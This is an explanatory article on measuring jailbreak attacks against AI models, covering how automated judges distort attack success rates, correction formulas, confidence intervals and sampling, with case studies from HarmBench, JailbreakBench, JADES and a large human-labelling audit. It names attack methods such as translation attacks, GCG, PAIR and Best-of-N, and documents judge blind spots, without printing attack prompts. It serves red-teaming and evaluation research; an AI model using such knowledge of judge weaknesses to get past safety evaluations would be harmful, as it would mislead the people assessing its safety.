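# Sampling design and judge error in evaluations of jailbreak attacks on AI models

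## What an attack success rate measures and how a judge distorts it

A jailbreak is a prompt built to make an AI model produce something it would normally refuse, such as working malware or instructions for making an explosive. Developers, academic groups and independent testers run jailbreaks against models and usually summarize the results as an attack success rate, the share of attacked requests, or of responses, that count as successes. People use these rates to rank models by safety, rank attacks by strength and check whether a new safeguard works.

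Researchers usually use an automated judge, often a language model, to label each response a success or a failure. Judges make mistakes, so careful researchers also have people label some of the responses and compare the two sets of labels. Whether a published difference between two target models (the models under attack) can be trusted depends on how the researchers chose the responses for people to label, how many were labelled, and whether the judge errs equally often on each model.

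### From a request to a rate

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 harmful requests. One request was for a letter full of false accusations to somebody's employer. One attack translated this request into another language, and software translated the response from the target model, Vicuna-7B, back into English. The result was a garbled restatement of the request, with no letter in it.

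The simplest judge in the study searches for stock refusal phrases and counts any response without one as a success. The restatement contains no such phrase, so it passed. The responses to all 50 requests passed, which gave the attack a 100% success rate on Vicuna. A second judge, the language model Qwen3-30B with written scoring criteria, passed 3 of the 50. Across the three target models, the translation attack scored 96.0% with the phrase search and 2.7% with Qwen3-30B. When Nguyen and colleagues read a set of 50 final responses from Vicuna, they found that 31 only translated the request back.

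Qwen3-30B is not always the stricter judge. On an attack that uses fictional scenarios, it counted 56 successes in 150 cases, while a third judge, a fine-tuned classifier, counted none. Nobody had checked Qwen3-30B against independent human labels for this task either, so the study shows that the judges disagree but not how often each one is wrong.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe the same chain in general terms in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A list of harmful requests represents a wider population of requests. The attack transforms each request into a prompt, the target model returns a response under particular settings, the judge labels it, and a counting rule turns the labels into a rate. The paper treats the judge as a substitute for an ideal criterion of success, such as an expert's ruling on whether the response breaks a stated policy. The true rate,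 θ, is the rate this criterion would give. The judge's labels give a different rate, p, which is only evidence about θ.

The attack success rate also depends on what a study counts. Some studies count successful responses, while others count requests with at least one success among several attempts. The two rates are equal when each request gets one response, and that case is enough to show how a judge distorts the rate.

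### Why people check only a sample

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested commercial models for the research organisation FAR.AI. In the first stage, they ran 1,500 attack variants on 40 requests against four target models, producing 240,000 responses. Reading them all at two minutes each would take 8,000 hours, or about four working years. Their judge used GPT-5.4-mini to score each response for compliance, relevance and the amount of expected harmful content, and a response had to clear a threshold on all three to count as a success. Five members of the team labelled 600 responses by hand.

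Besides taking time, human review sometimes requires a chemist or a security engineer to assess a response properly, and much of the material is unpleasant or dangerous to read. Nguyen and colleagues advise that any formal review should protect annotators from unnecessary exposure to it.

### The judge's verdicts against human labels

In an invented study of 1,000 responses, 200 are true successes. We assume for now that people label every response correctly. The judge flags 180 of the 200 true successes as successes, and also flags 120 of the 800 failures as successes.

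| | True success | True failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: success | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Judge: failure | 20 | 680 | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The usual measures of a judge all come from these four counts.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, R (also sensitivity) | flagged true successes ÷ all true successes | 180/200 = 0.90 |
| False-positive rate, F (one minus specificity) | flagged failures ÷ all true failures | 120/800 = 0.15 |
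| Precision | flagged true successes ÷ all flagged responses | 180/300 = 0.60 |
| Accuracy | correct verdicts ÷ all verdicts | 860/1,000 = 0.86 |
| Youden's J | R − F | 0.75 |
| Cohen's kappa | (accuracy − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) | 0.24/0.38 = 0.63 |

Chance agreement in the last row is the agreement expected if one rater flagged 30% of the responses at random and the other flagged 20% at random. They would agree on 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.62 of the responses.

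So a judge that is right 86% of the time reports a success rate of 30% when the true rate is 20%. It makes 120 false alarms and 20 misses because failed attacks outnumber successful ones four to one.

Recall and the false-positive rate each use one column of the first table, so they stay put when the balance of successes and failures changes, provided the responses within each column are as easy or hard to judge as before. Precision uses a row, which mixes the columns. The same judge, with R at 0.90 and F at 0.15, looks quite different on target models with other true rates:

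| True rate | Reported rate | Precision | Accuracy | Kappa | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.75% | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A precision of 0.60 on one target model and 0.86 on another is therefore no evidence that the judge's error rates differ between them. On a well-defended model with a true attack success rate of 5%, three out of four reported successes are false.

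Accuracy varies less but can be more misleading. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 labelled responses, 83 of which are violations. Judge A caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms; judge B caught 47 and raised 69. Judge B has the higher accuracy, 0.90 against 0.85, but a program that never flagged anything would score 0.92. Judge A has the higher Youden's J, 0.61 against 0.49, and that program's J would be zero. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing a judge by J or the equivalent "balanced accuracy" (the mean of recall and specificity). In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for accuracy.

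Kappa also needs care because its value depends on how much chance agreement one subtracts. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the researchers labelled 80 responses from prompts on which the judge had given two models opposite verdicts, which they expected to be the hard cases. They agreed with the judge on 91% and assumed 50% chance agreement, which gave a kappa of (0.91 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.82. With the 62% chance agreement of the invented study, the same 91% would give 0.76. Neither figure describes the judge on ordinary responses, because the researchers did not sample those.

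### Human labels are fallible too

So far we have treated the human label as the truth. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explicitly make the same assumption in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, where they suppose that people agree on the labels or that a fixed protocol has settled any disagreement. In practice, labellers can disagree in ways that a protocol doesn't settle.

The FAR.AI labellers knew red teaming but were not specialists in chemistry or biology. For the most technical requests they asked whether a response was specific enough for a specialist to check, and left open whether it was correct. A second person labelled a fifth of the 600 responses, and the two people's labels agreed with a kappa of 0.80. (That figure compares people with people. The judge's own kappa against the final human labels, worked out from the published counts, is about 0.77.)

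Timm and colleagues then reviewed the 84 responses on which the judge and the human labeller disagreed. Reviewers who saw neither the judge's verdict nor the first label overturned 18 of the human labels. Agreement between the judge and the human labels rose from 86.0% to 89.0%, and the share of true successes that the judge missed fell from 28.5% to 23.6%. For the target model GPT-5.5, the first labels contained five true successes, all of which the judge had missed; after the review there were none. But nobody relabelled the 516 responses on which the judge and labeller had agreed, and some of those are presumably shared mistakes. Reviewing only disagreements can only make a judge look better, so the 89.0% is probably slightly too high.

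Human annotators are not always consistent either. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one annotator relabelled 124 responses after an interval and gave the same label to 115 of them (93%). On responses where five runs of the automated grader had disagreed, the annotator agreed with the grader's final label about as often as expected by chance (kappa = 0.01). The grader had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.69 against the annotator's labels, on a sample made up largely of such difficult cases. These figures measure agreement with one person's reading of the criterion. Epidemiologists face the same problem when no reference test for a disease is perfect, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* introduces their methods for dealing with it.

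### From the reported rate back to the true rate

Split the responses into true successes, a share θ, and true failures, a share 1 − θ. The judge flags a fraction R of the successes and a fraction F of the failures. Adding the two groups of flagged responses gives the reported rate:

p = θR + (1 − θ)F

In the invented study this is 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.30. Collecting the terms in θ gives p = F + θ(R − F), which is a straight line. Its intercept is F, so this judge would give a measured rate of 15% for a model on which no attack ever succeeded. Its slope is R − F = 0.75, which is Youden's J, so two target models with true rates 20 points apart will appear only 15 points apart.

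The judged success rate equals the true rate θ only when θ = F/(1 − R + F), which is 60% here. The judge overstates success rates below that point and understates those above it. Lee and colleagues show that this holds for any judge that is imperfect but better than chance. The size of the error therefore depends on the true rate, even when R and F stay the same.

The comparison fails altogether if R and F differ between target models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models whose true attack success rates are both 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. On average the judge reports 60% for one model and 46% for the other, only because its mix of false positives and false negatives differs between them.

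Solving the straight line for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p − F)/(R − F)

With the numbers above, the corrected success rate is (0.30 − 0.15)/(0.90 − 0.15) = 0.20. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the abstract of *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen call the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is. The frequency of flagged responses is likewise a bad estimate of how often attacks succeed.

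There is a second route to θ through precision. Responses that are both flagged and truly successful make up a share θR of the data if one starts from the true successes, and a share p × precision if one starts from the flagged responses. These are the same responses, so

θ = p × precision / R

and 0.30 × 0.60/0.90 is again 0.20. Here the precision has to come from the same population as p, since it moves with the true rate. Recall still requires labels on responses that the judge did not flag, because that is where the misses are.

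The correction adds uncertainty to the estimate. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) had a positive rapid HIV test. A validation study had estimated the test's sensitivity at 0.941 and its specificity at 0.969. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. About four fifths of the variance came from uncertainty in the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

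Dividing by R − F, which is J, also magnifies any error in the numerator. A one-point error in p becomes an error of 1.3 points in θ for the judge in the invented study, and of ten points for a judge with a J of 0.10. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, therefore recommends reporting J before anyone relies on a corrected rate.

Sometimes the formula returns an impossible answer. If the judge with F at 0.15 gave a rate of 10% for some target model, the corrected rate would be −6.7%. This can happen by chance in a small sample. Otherwise, it means that the error rates used in the formula are wrong for these responses. Edwards and colleagues state that the method requires sensitivity and specificity to be the same in the main study as in the validation data.

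### Drawing the sample

In a random sample, every response is equally likely to be selected, so the sample has roughly the same mix as the full data. This makes rates easy to estimate, but recall is harder to estimate efficiently because few of the sampled responses may be true successes. At a true success rate of 5%, 200 random responses contain only about ten. A stratified sample fixes in advance how many responses to draw from each group, or stratum, such as the responses from each target model. A balanced sample takes equal numbers from each group, regardless of the groups' shares of the full data.

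Timm and colleagues used both approaches. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, against which attacks rarely succeeded, they drew 100 responses per model at random. None of those 200 responses was a true success according to the final labels, so this part of the sample can be used to estimate the judge's false-positive rate but not its recall. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they drew 400 responses, stratified by request set, model and type of harm, and balanced between those the judge had flagged and those it had not.

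Balancing the sample between responses the judge flagged and those it didn't ensures that it contains plenty of true successes, but distorts the estimate of the judge's recall. Among these 400 responses, people confirmed 188 of the 194 that the judge finally flagged and found 58 true successes among the other 206, so the judge caught 188 of 246, or 76%. If the judge had flagged only a tenth of the full data and the same proportions held among flagged and unflagged responses, its recall there would be about 28%, because the unflagged group would be much larger and contain more missed successes. Correcting for this requires weighting each labelled response by the number of responses it represents in the full data (its design weight), but the published error rates use the raw counts.

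A distortion of this sort is a bias, as are the judge's own errors, and labelling more responses by the same method does not reduce either. If the invented study used a million responses, the measured rate would still be 30%, with a margin of error of about a tenth of a percentage point, while the true rate would still be 20%. Sampling error, which comes from the chance selection of responses, does shrink with more data, halving when an unbiased sample grows fourfold. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same distinction between validity and reliability, and warn that confidence intervals and significance tests address only reliability.

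### The Wilson interval

A 95% confidence interval expresses sampling error. If researchers repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. The textbook interval is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It is unreliable in small samples and when the share is near 0 or 1, as judge error rates often are. In simulations with 100 observations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), such intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer observations. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval instead.

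Wilson's method looks for every true share that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error computed from the candidate true share. For an observed share q among n labels, and z = 1.96, the limits are

[q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Suppose people have found 20 true successes and the judge flagged 18 of them, for an estimated recall of 0.90. The textbook interval runs from 0.77 to 1.03, although recall can't exceed 1, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.70 to 0.97. With 180 out of 200, the Wilson interval narrows to 0.85 to 0.93. The Wilson interval also works when the count is zero. The FAR.AI judge raised no false alarms on 100 failures from Claude Opus 4.7, so the Wilson interval for its false-positive rate there runs from 0 to 3.7%, while the textbook interval would have zero width.

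The formula treats the labels as independent, but labels that share a prompt or a model are clustered and carry less information than the same number of independent labels, which lowers a study's power to detect a real difference. Even if the labels were independent, 20 true successes would be too few for a precise correction. With a reported rate of 30% and F fixed at 0.15, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a corrected success rate anywhere from 18% to 27% across the interval for recall.

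## One labelled set for every judge: HarmBench's 596 completions

Many researchers avoid the cost of human labelling by reusing labels from an earlier project. They run their judge on the earlier project's responses, compare its verdicts with the human labels, and assume that it will err about as often on their own responses. Researchers have done this with a labelled set from HarmBench, a benchmark released in early 2024.

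### How HarmBench drew its set

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, ran 18 attack methods against 33 target models and defences, using 510 harmful requests. Their main judge is a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that they trained to classify whether a response carries out the request. To test this classifier, they picked about 600 responses from the output of all the target models under all the attacks, in pairs of one response that it had flagged and one that it had not. The total is consistent with one pair for each of the 300 text requests that don't concern copyright. They built a separate judge for the copyright requests.

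Three people labelled each response and the majority decided, according to *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), which later reused 596 of the responses. The paper's counts imply 270 successes and 326 failures among those 596, a success rate of 45%. That rate results largely from the pairing of flagged and unflagged responses, so it doesn't show how often the attacks worked.

Under the labellers' written criteria, a response counted if the target model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if the resulting code had errors. Responses that were vague, very short or only discussed the request did not count. Mazeika and colleagues chose this standard to separate a model's competence from its safeguards, since a weak model that tries to write malware and fails has still not refused.

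HarmBench's classifier agreed with the human labels on 93.2% of the responses. GPT-4, with instructions from an earlier paper, agreed on 88.4%, a search for refusal phrases on 69.9%, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, on 66.9%. But the developers had used the same labels to build their classifier. They adjusted GPT-4's instructions until its verdicts matched the labels well, then trained the classifier over 15 rounds to copy GPT-4 and saw its accuracy on the labels rise. The classifier would therefore probably do somewhat worse on new responses of the same kind. We don't know how closely the three labellers agreed with each other, because the appendix has the words "Inter-annotator agreement" where the figure should be.

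The project also released a second classifier for attackers to use during development, so that nobody tunes an attack on the judge that will score it. The main classifier made 41 errors on the labelled set and the second made 51. Both misjudged the same 26 responses, whereas unrelated errors would have overlapped on only three or four. Their shared training data may explain the overlap. A researcher who used one classifier to confirm the other's verdicts would miss many of the mistakes.

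### JailbreakBench and the price of a false alarm

The final labelled set in *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has 300 items. For 200 of them, the researchers used three attack methods on requests from an older collection, and three experts labelled each result. The researchers generated 160 of the 200 attack prompts on a single target model, Vicuna. The other 100 items are harmless examples from XSTest, a collection designed to catch models that refuse safe requests, so at least a third of the set is material that an attack study would not normally contain.

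On this set, Llama-3-70B and GPT-4 each agreed with the human labels more than 90% of the time. The HarmBench classifier agreed 78.3% of the time, compared with 93.2% on HarmBench's own set. Its false-positive rate on this set was 26.8%, and many of the false positives were on the harmless examples.

The JailbreakBench team prioritised a low false-positive rate when choosing a judge. For the first version of the benchmark, which had only 100 labelled items, they picked Llama Guard even though it missed 47% of the jailbreaks. For the final version they picked Llama-3-70B, partly because its weights are public and its false-positive rate was relatively low. They accepted that a cautious judge may lower the measured success of every attack because they preferred this to counting harmless responses as jailbreaks.

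The formula for the reported rate, p = θR + (1 − θ)F, gives another reason for their preference. If the true success rate is 5%, raising the false-positive rate by one point adds 0.95 points to the reported rate, 19 times the 0.05 points that lowering recall by one point takes away. In HarmBench's labelled set, where 45% of responses are successes, the two effects are almost equal in size. A low false-positive rate is therefore most valuable on well-defended target models, where few attacks succeed. Several of JailbreakBench's own results are that low, such as the 3% and 4% that one attack scored on Llama-2 and GPT-4. A judge that misses half the successes distorts the reported rate far more on a target model where most attacks succeed.

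### Four judges on the same responses

Gao used the HarmBench classifier and three small general-purpose language models to judge the 596 HarmBench responses. The language models were given a short instruction to grade each response. The last three columns below are calculated from the published precision, recall and counts.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Responses flagged | Reported rate | Reported ÷ true |
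|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 315 | 52.9% | 1.17 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 216 | 36.2% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 50 | 8.4% | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 18 | 3.0% | 0.07 |

The true rate is 45.3% in every row. Since θ = p × precision / R, the ratio of the reported rate to the true rate is recall divided by precision, so those two figures are enough to calculate how far a judge moves the result on the labelled set. Qwen2.5-7B has the best precision, 0.94, and a reader who saw only that figure would probably trust it, but it misses more than four fifths of the successes.

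Gao recommends publishing a corrected rate alongside the raw one, calculated by multiplying the raw rate by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier, this gives 44.1%, close to the true rate of 45.3%, because the classifier's recall is nearly 1. For Phi-3.5-mini, it lowers the rate from 36.2% to 29.4%, further from the true rate. Gao notes that the correction does not fix low recall. It also makes the estimate worse for any judge that already reports too few successes.

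The comparison favours the HarmBench classifier, because its developers had worked with these labels. Gao did not tune the instructions for the general-purpose models and says that their low recall may be partly due to the wording. These models are also small, so the results are weak evidence of how a frontier model would perform as a judge. The classifier made 59 errors, compared with 41 in its original test. Gao ran a compressed copy, but its verdicts differed from the original classifier's stored verdicts on only about eight responses, so compression cannot explain all 18 extra errors.

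### Precision at a success rate of 5%

Suppose a researcher takes the HarmBench classifier's error rates from this set and applies them to a well-defended target model with a true success rate of 5%. Recall is 263/270 = 0.974 and the false-positive rate is 52/326 = 0.160. Out of 1,000 responses, 50 are successes and the judge flags about 49 of them. It also flags about 152 of the 950 failures. The reported rate is 20%, and

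precision = 49/(49 + 152) = 0.24

So precision falls from 0.835 to 0.24. Multiplying the reported 20% by the old precision would give 16.7%, more than three times the true rate of 5%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would recover the 5% if recall and the false-positive rate have not changed.

HarmBench's own results suggest that the error rates measured on the labelled set don't always hold. Mazeika and colleagues trained one target model to resist attacks, and its measured success rate under a strong attack was 5.9%. If the classifier's false-positive rate were 16% on this model's responses, the measured rate should have been at least 16% even if every attack had failed. Putting 5.9% into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a true rate of about −12%. Random variation is unlikely to explain so large a gap, so the classifier must have had a much lower false-positive rate on this model's responses than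 on the labelled set.

The team's balanced sampling probably explains much of this, since it distorts the raw error rates as it did in the FAR.AI study. In the labelled set, 52 of the 315 flagged responses were failures, while only 7 of the 281 unflagged ones were successes. If the classifier had flagged a tenth of the full data, and those proportions held in each group, its false-positive rate there would be 1.8% and its recall 0.79. (This assumes that the version used to pick the responses was much like the final one.)

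Failed attacks also differ in how hard they are to judge. Classifiers rarely mistake a plain refusal for a successful attack, and a well-defended model produces many plain refusals. Long, evasive answers are harder to classify. Error rates measured on one set of responses therefore apply to another only if it has a similar mix of easy and hard cases, and precision carries over only if the attack success rate is similar too. The figure of 0.24 is correct for failures like those in HarmBench's set, but could be far too pessimistic for a model that mostly refuses.

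### A set with the refusals taken out

For *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a set very different from HarmBench's. They combined 60 requests with 11 attack methods, collected responses from one target model, GPT-4o mini, and discarded every response containing a refusal phrase. They labelled 330 of the rest, 73 of them (22%) as successes. Their criterion is stricter than HarmBench's, since a response must give a complete, clear and relevant answer, and a failed attempt does not count.

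On these responses, the HarmBench classifier had a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.81. The lower success rate explains part of the fall in precision. With its original error rates, the classifier would have had a precision of 0.63 on a set with 22% successes. Precision fell the remaining ten points because recall dropped from 0.97 to 0.81 and the false-positive rate, worked out from the counts, rose from 16% to 21%.

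The classifier's 21% false-positive rate depends heavily on leaving out refusals. If the set had also included 330 plain refusals, and the classifier had rejected them all, the rate would have been 9%. The more useful figure depends on which responses a researcher wants to judge. The stricter criterion could also account for some of the extra false alarms, because a clumsy attempt at the task counts as a success under HarmBench's rules but not here.

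The HarmBench classifier's false-positive rate might be 16%, 21% or 27%, depending on the labelled set, and it must be lower than any of these on a hardened target model. A larger audit in 2026 found judges whose accuracy was near chance on the responses it tested.

### JADES and partial success

People can also agree on what a response contains but disagree on whether it is enough to count as a success. For *JADES*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2025) generated 4,160 responses from 260 requests, five attack methods and four target models, and drew 400 at random. Three people labelled each response as failed, partially successful or successful, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.823 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The set, JailbreakQR, has 145 failures, 138 partial successes and 117 full successes. Its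 success rate is 64% if partial successes count and 29% if they don't.

The paper's judge, also called JADES, breaks a request into as many as five weighted sub-questions. It finds the sentences in the response that bear on each one, scores the answers from 0 to 1 and adds up the weighted scores. A total above 0.25 counts as at least a partial success. On this looser definition, JADES matched the human labels on 98.5% of the 400 responses. It was much stricter about full success, which has a threshold of 0.75, and downgraded 48 of the 117 responses that people had labelled fully successful.

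Chu and colleagues then used JADES to re-score attacks on the 100 JailbreakBench requests. An attack known as LAA had scored 93% on GPT-3.5-Turbo with JailbreakBench's judge. With JADES it scored 69%, and only 14% of the responses were full successes. The change was far from uniform across target models:

| Target model | LAA success rate, JailbreakBench's judge | LAA success rate, JADES |
|---|---|---|
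| Llama-2 | 90% | 49% |
| Vicuna | 89% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 93% | 69% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 72% |

GPT-4 looks safest of the four models in the first column and least safe in the second. Applying the same correction to every model could not produce this reversal, because the Rogan–Gladen formula with one pair of error rates preserves the models' order whenever the judge is better than chance. JailbreakBench's judge and JADES must therefore differ in how they treat the responses of particular models.

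The JADES figures are more credible here because the 400 labelled responses came from the same five attacks and four target models. But the 14% for GPT-3.5-Turbo is probably too low. JADES found only 59% of the full successes in the labelled set, with a precision of 0.986. If those rates hold for GPT-3.5-Turbo, the share of full successes is about 0.14 × 0.986/0.59, or 23%.

### Six evaluators compared

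By 2026 a researcher could choose among several published judges, each of which had done well in its developers' own tests. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them on JailbreakQR and on the 330 responses from the JailMeter project. Five need a general-purpose language model to read the responses, and Mu used the same one for all five, a Qwen model altered so that it would not refuse to handle harmful text. The sixth was the HarmBench classifier.

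JADES was the most accurate judge on both sets, scoring 92.3% on JailbreakQR and 95.2% on the JailMeter responses, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the response is, came second with 89.5% and 93.0%. The HarmBench classifier was third. JailbreakBench's judge did worse. On the JailMeter responses, its accuracy was 85.5% but its precision was only 0.65.

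The order of the leading judges was much more stable than their error rates, which is encouraging for anyone using a shared set to choose a judge. Developers' figures were less dependable. JADES fell from 98.5% to 92.3% on JailbreakQR, and JailMeter, which had scored 97.3% on its own dataset, finished behind JADES there. The change of language model is one likely cause. Chu and colleagues had already found that JADES gave very different verdicts with GPT-4.1, which often refused to process the material.

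StrongREJECT is a more extreme case. Huang and colleagues measured its recall on their dataset at 26%, while Mu's figures for the same dataset imply about 89%. The name "StrongREJECT" can refer either to a set of scoring instructions used with any language model or to a small model that its developers trained for scoring. Unless a study gives the judge's version and underlying model, readers can't tell which error rates to expect.

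Mu's results also contain a discrepancy. Under the stated rule that partial successes count, JailbreakQR should contain 255 successes, but the published scores imply about 211. Until somebody explains the difference, the drop from 98.5% to 92.3% is hard to interpret, since some of it may come from the labels rather than the judge.

### What a common set is good for

Mu argues that when research groups each validate a judge on different data, they waste effort and produce results that nobody can compare. Sharing a labelled set does save effort, since HarmBench's took nearly 1,800 individual human verdicts to make and Gao could test four judges against it on one free graphics processor. Anyone who doubts Gao's results can run the same judges on the same responses.

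Judges can also be compared more precisely when they label the same items. On the JailMeter responses, JADES made 16 errors and StrongREJECT made 23. If StrongREJECT made the same 16 errors and seven more, all seven disagreements would go against the same judge, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time if the two were equally good. If they had no errors in common, a gap of seven or more would arise by chance about a third of the time. This comparison requires both judges' verdicts on each response in a shared set, not just their error totals. Some archives keep these verdicts, including the *JailbreakBench* collection from Stanford's AIMS lab, which stores 2,001 items with the decisions of current and past judges so that later researchers can see where the judges disagree.

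A common set also becomes outdated. Most of the responses in HarmBench's and JailbreakBench's sets came from models of 2023 and early 2024, and newer models may refuse, hedge or comply in ways that those labels don't cover. Developers who keep testing on the same few hundred responses will also tend to build judges that suit those responses, as happened with HarmBench's classifier from the start. Gao advises researchers to report a judge's precision and recall on a human-labelled subset of the data they are scoring. Those labels can also be used to correct the success rate.

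## Labelling only what a judge flagged: the 6,642-label audit

Testing a judge on the responses that a study is scoring avoids the problems of a borrowed set, but the researchers still have to decide which responses people will read. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) collected 6,642 human labels on responses to jailbreak attacks, about eleven times as many as in HarmBench's set, and concluded that judges do only slightly better than a coin flip on such responses. Yet the HarmBench classifier, one of the judges it audited, was right 88.3% of the time on JailbreakQR in Mu's comparison. Much of the gap probably comes from an early decision in the audit to have people label only responses that another judge had already flagged.

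### Requests, target models and labels

The researchers drew 100 requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench's test set, because using all 400 would have left too few labels for each combination of attack and target model. The target models were Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen3-32B, all with public weights. The researchers avoided commercial models because providers change or withdraw them without notice and submitting harmful requests often led to account suspensions.

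They ran five attacks on each target model: a baseline, GCG, PAIR, GCG-REINFORCE and Best-of-N. The baseline repeats the plain request and samples several responses. GCG-REINFORCE uses a judge's scores to guide its search. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the response that a judge rates as most harmful, so every extra try is another chance of a false positive.

People saw the original request and the response, and scored the response from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A response that scored 3 (partial compliance with heavy caveats) or higher counted as harmful, and so as a success for the attack. As in HarmBench, a failed attempt to comply could still count.

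The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves. After passing a ten-example quiz, annotators working through the company Labelbox labelled the other 4,272. When the researchers reviewed 90 assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts on whether a response was harmful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* contains some conflicting figures. The introduction gives 6,442 labels, but the two batches add up to 6,642, the number in the abstract and the conference listing. More seriously, the paper describes 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the data and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The percentages are swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The counts must be right, because the researchers also report that the scores became steadily rarer from 1 to 5. The three harmful scores are therefore the rarest, so together they can't make up more than 60% of the labels. The paper links to the data, and anyone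 who reuses the labels should recount them first.

With so few harmful responses, even a 5% rate of labelling errors could matter. If 5% of all labels were wrong, and every error were a harmless response marked as harmful, almost a quarter of the harmful labels would be wrong. A perfect judge would then score only about 88% on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless labels, which is still far above the judges' actual scores.

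### Scores close to chance

For the main comparison, the researchers took equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses from each of the 20 pairings of attack and target model, which left 2,746 responses. They tested four judges from 2024 on these responses: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. Many judges performed close to random guessing.

Judge accuracy varied with the target model. The HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and 58% accurate on Gemma-27B's. Averaged over judges and attacks, responses from smaller target models were slightly harder to judge than those from larger ones. Accuracy also varied by attack, by type of harm and, most of all, by individual request.

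An average pairing contains about 137 responses, so each of those two accuracies has a margin of error of about eight points. The 13-point difference between them has a margin of about 12 points, before accounting for the many responses that share a request. The difference is also one of the more striking contrasts among 80 combinations of judge, attack and target model. It is therefore weak evidence that this classifier errs more on Llama than on Gemma, although the general pattern of low scores is too consistent to be chance.

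A badly chosen threshold could make a good judge look poor. To check for this, the researchers calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B's responses, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 under GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 under GCG. With about 70 responses of each kind per attack, 0.48 is indistinguishable from chance and 0.64 is only slightly better, so changing the threshold would not make JailJudge a good judge of these responses.

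Combining judges did not help either. Schwinn and colleagues measured agreement with a "concordance" score,

S = 1 − H(q), where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

and q is the share of judges that flag a response. With four judges, S is 1 if they all agree, 0.19 if they split three to one and 0 if they split evenly. On several requests the judges were almost unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels.

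The researchers also collected 971 responses on which at most one judge had been right, as a stress test for future judges. They then measured each judge's accuracy on responses that all the others had got wrong, to see whether the difficulty carried over between judges. Three judges with overall accuracies between 51% and 59% scored between 17% and 30% on these. Schwinn and colleagues take this as a sign that some responses are hard for every judge, but a simpler explanation may be that the judges all flag most harmless responses. If all four judges flag 90% of harmful responses and 80% of harmless ones, then nearly every response that three of them get wrong is harmless, and the fourth will be right about 20% of the time even if its errors are otherwise unrelated to theirs.

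A second new dataset, ReliableBench, keeps the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate. Average accuracy on these is 70%, compared with 57% for all 100 requests in the text, or 53% in the graph's caption. Part of that improvement must be luck, because the researchers chose the requests using the same responses on which they report the gain. Even if there were no real differences between requests, picking the best 41 based on 27 responses each would raise the average by roughly five to nine points, depending on how much the judges' errors overlap. Testing the judges on new responses to the same 41 requests would give a fairer figure.

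### Why people saw only flagged responses

The researchers first scored every response from 0 to 1 with a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT. They sent only the responses that scored above 0.5 to human labellers.

The researchers labelled only flagged attempts because of cost. In most attempts the target model refuses, hedges heavily or produces something irrelevant, and with up to 10,000 attempts per request, a random sample would consist almost entirely of these failures. The researchers expected people and judges to agree on nearly all of them, so labelling them would have used up the budget and revealed few disagreements.

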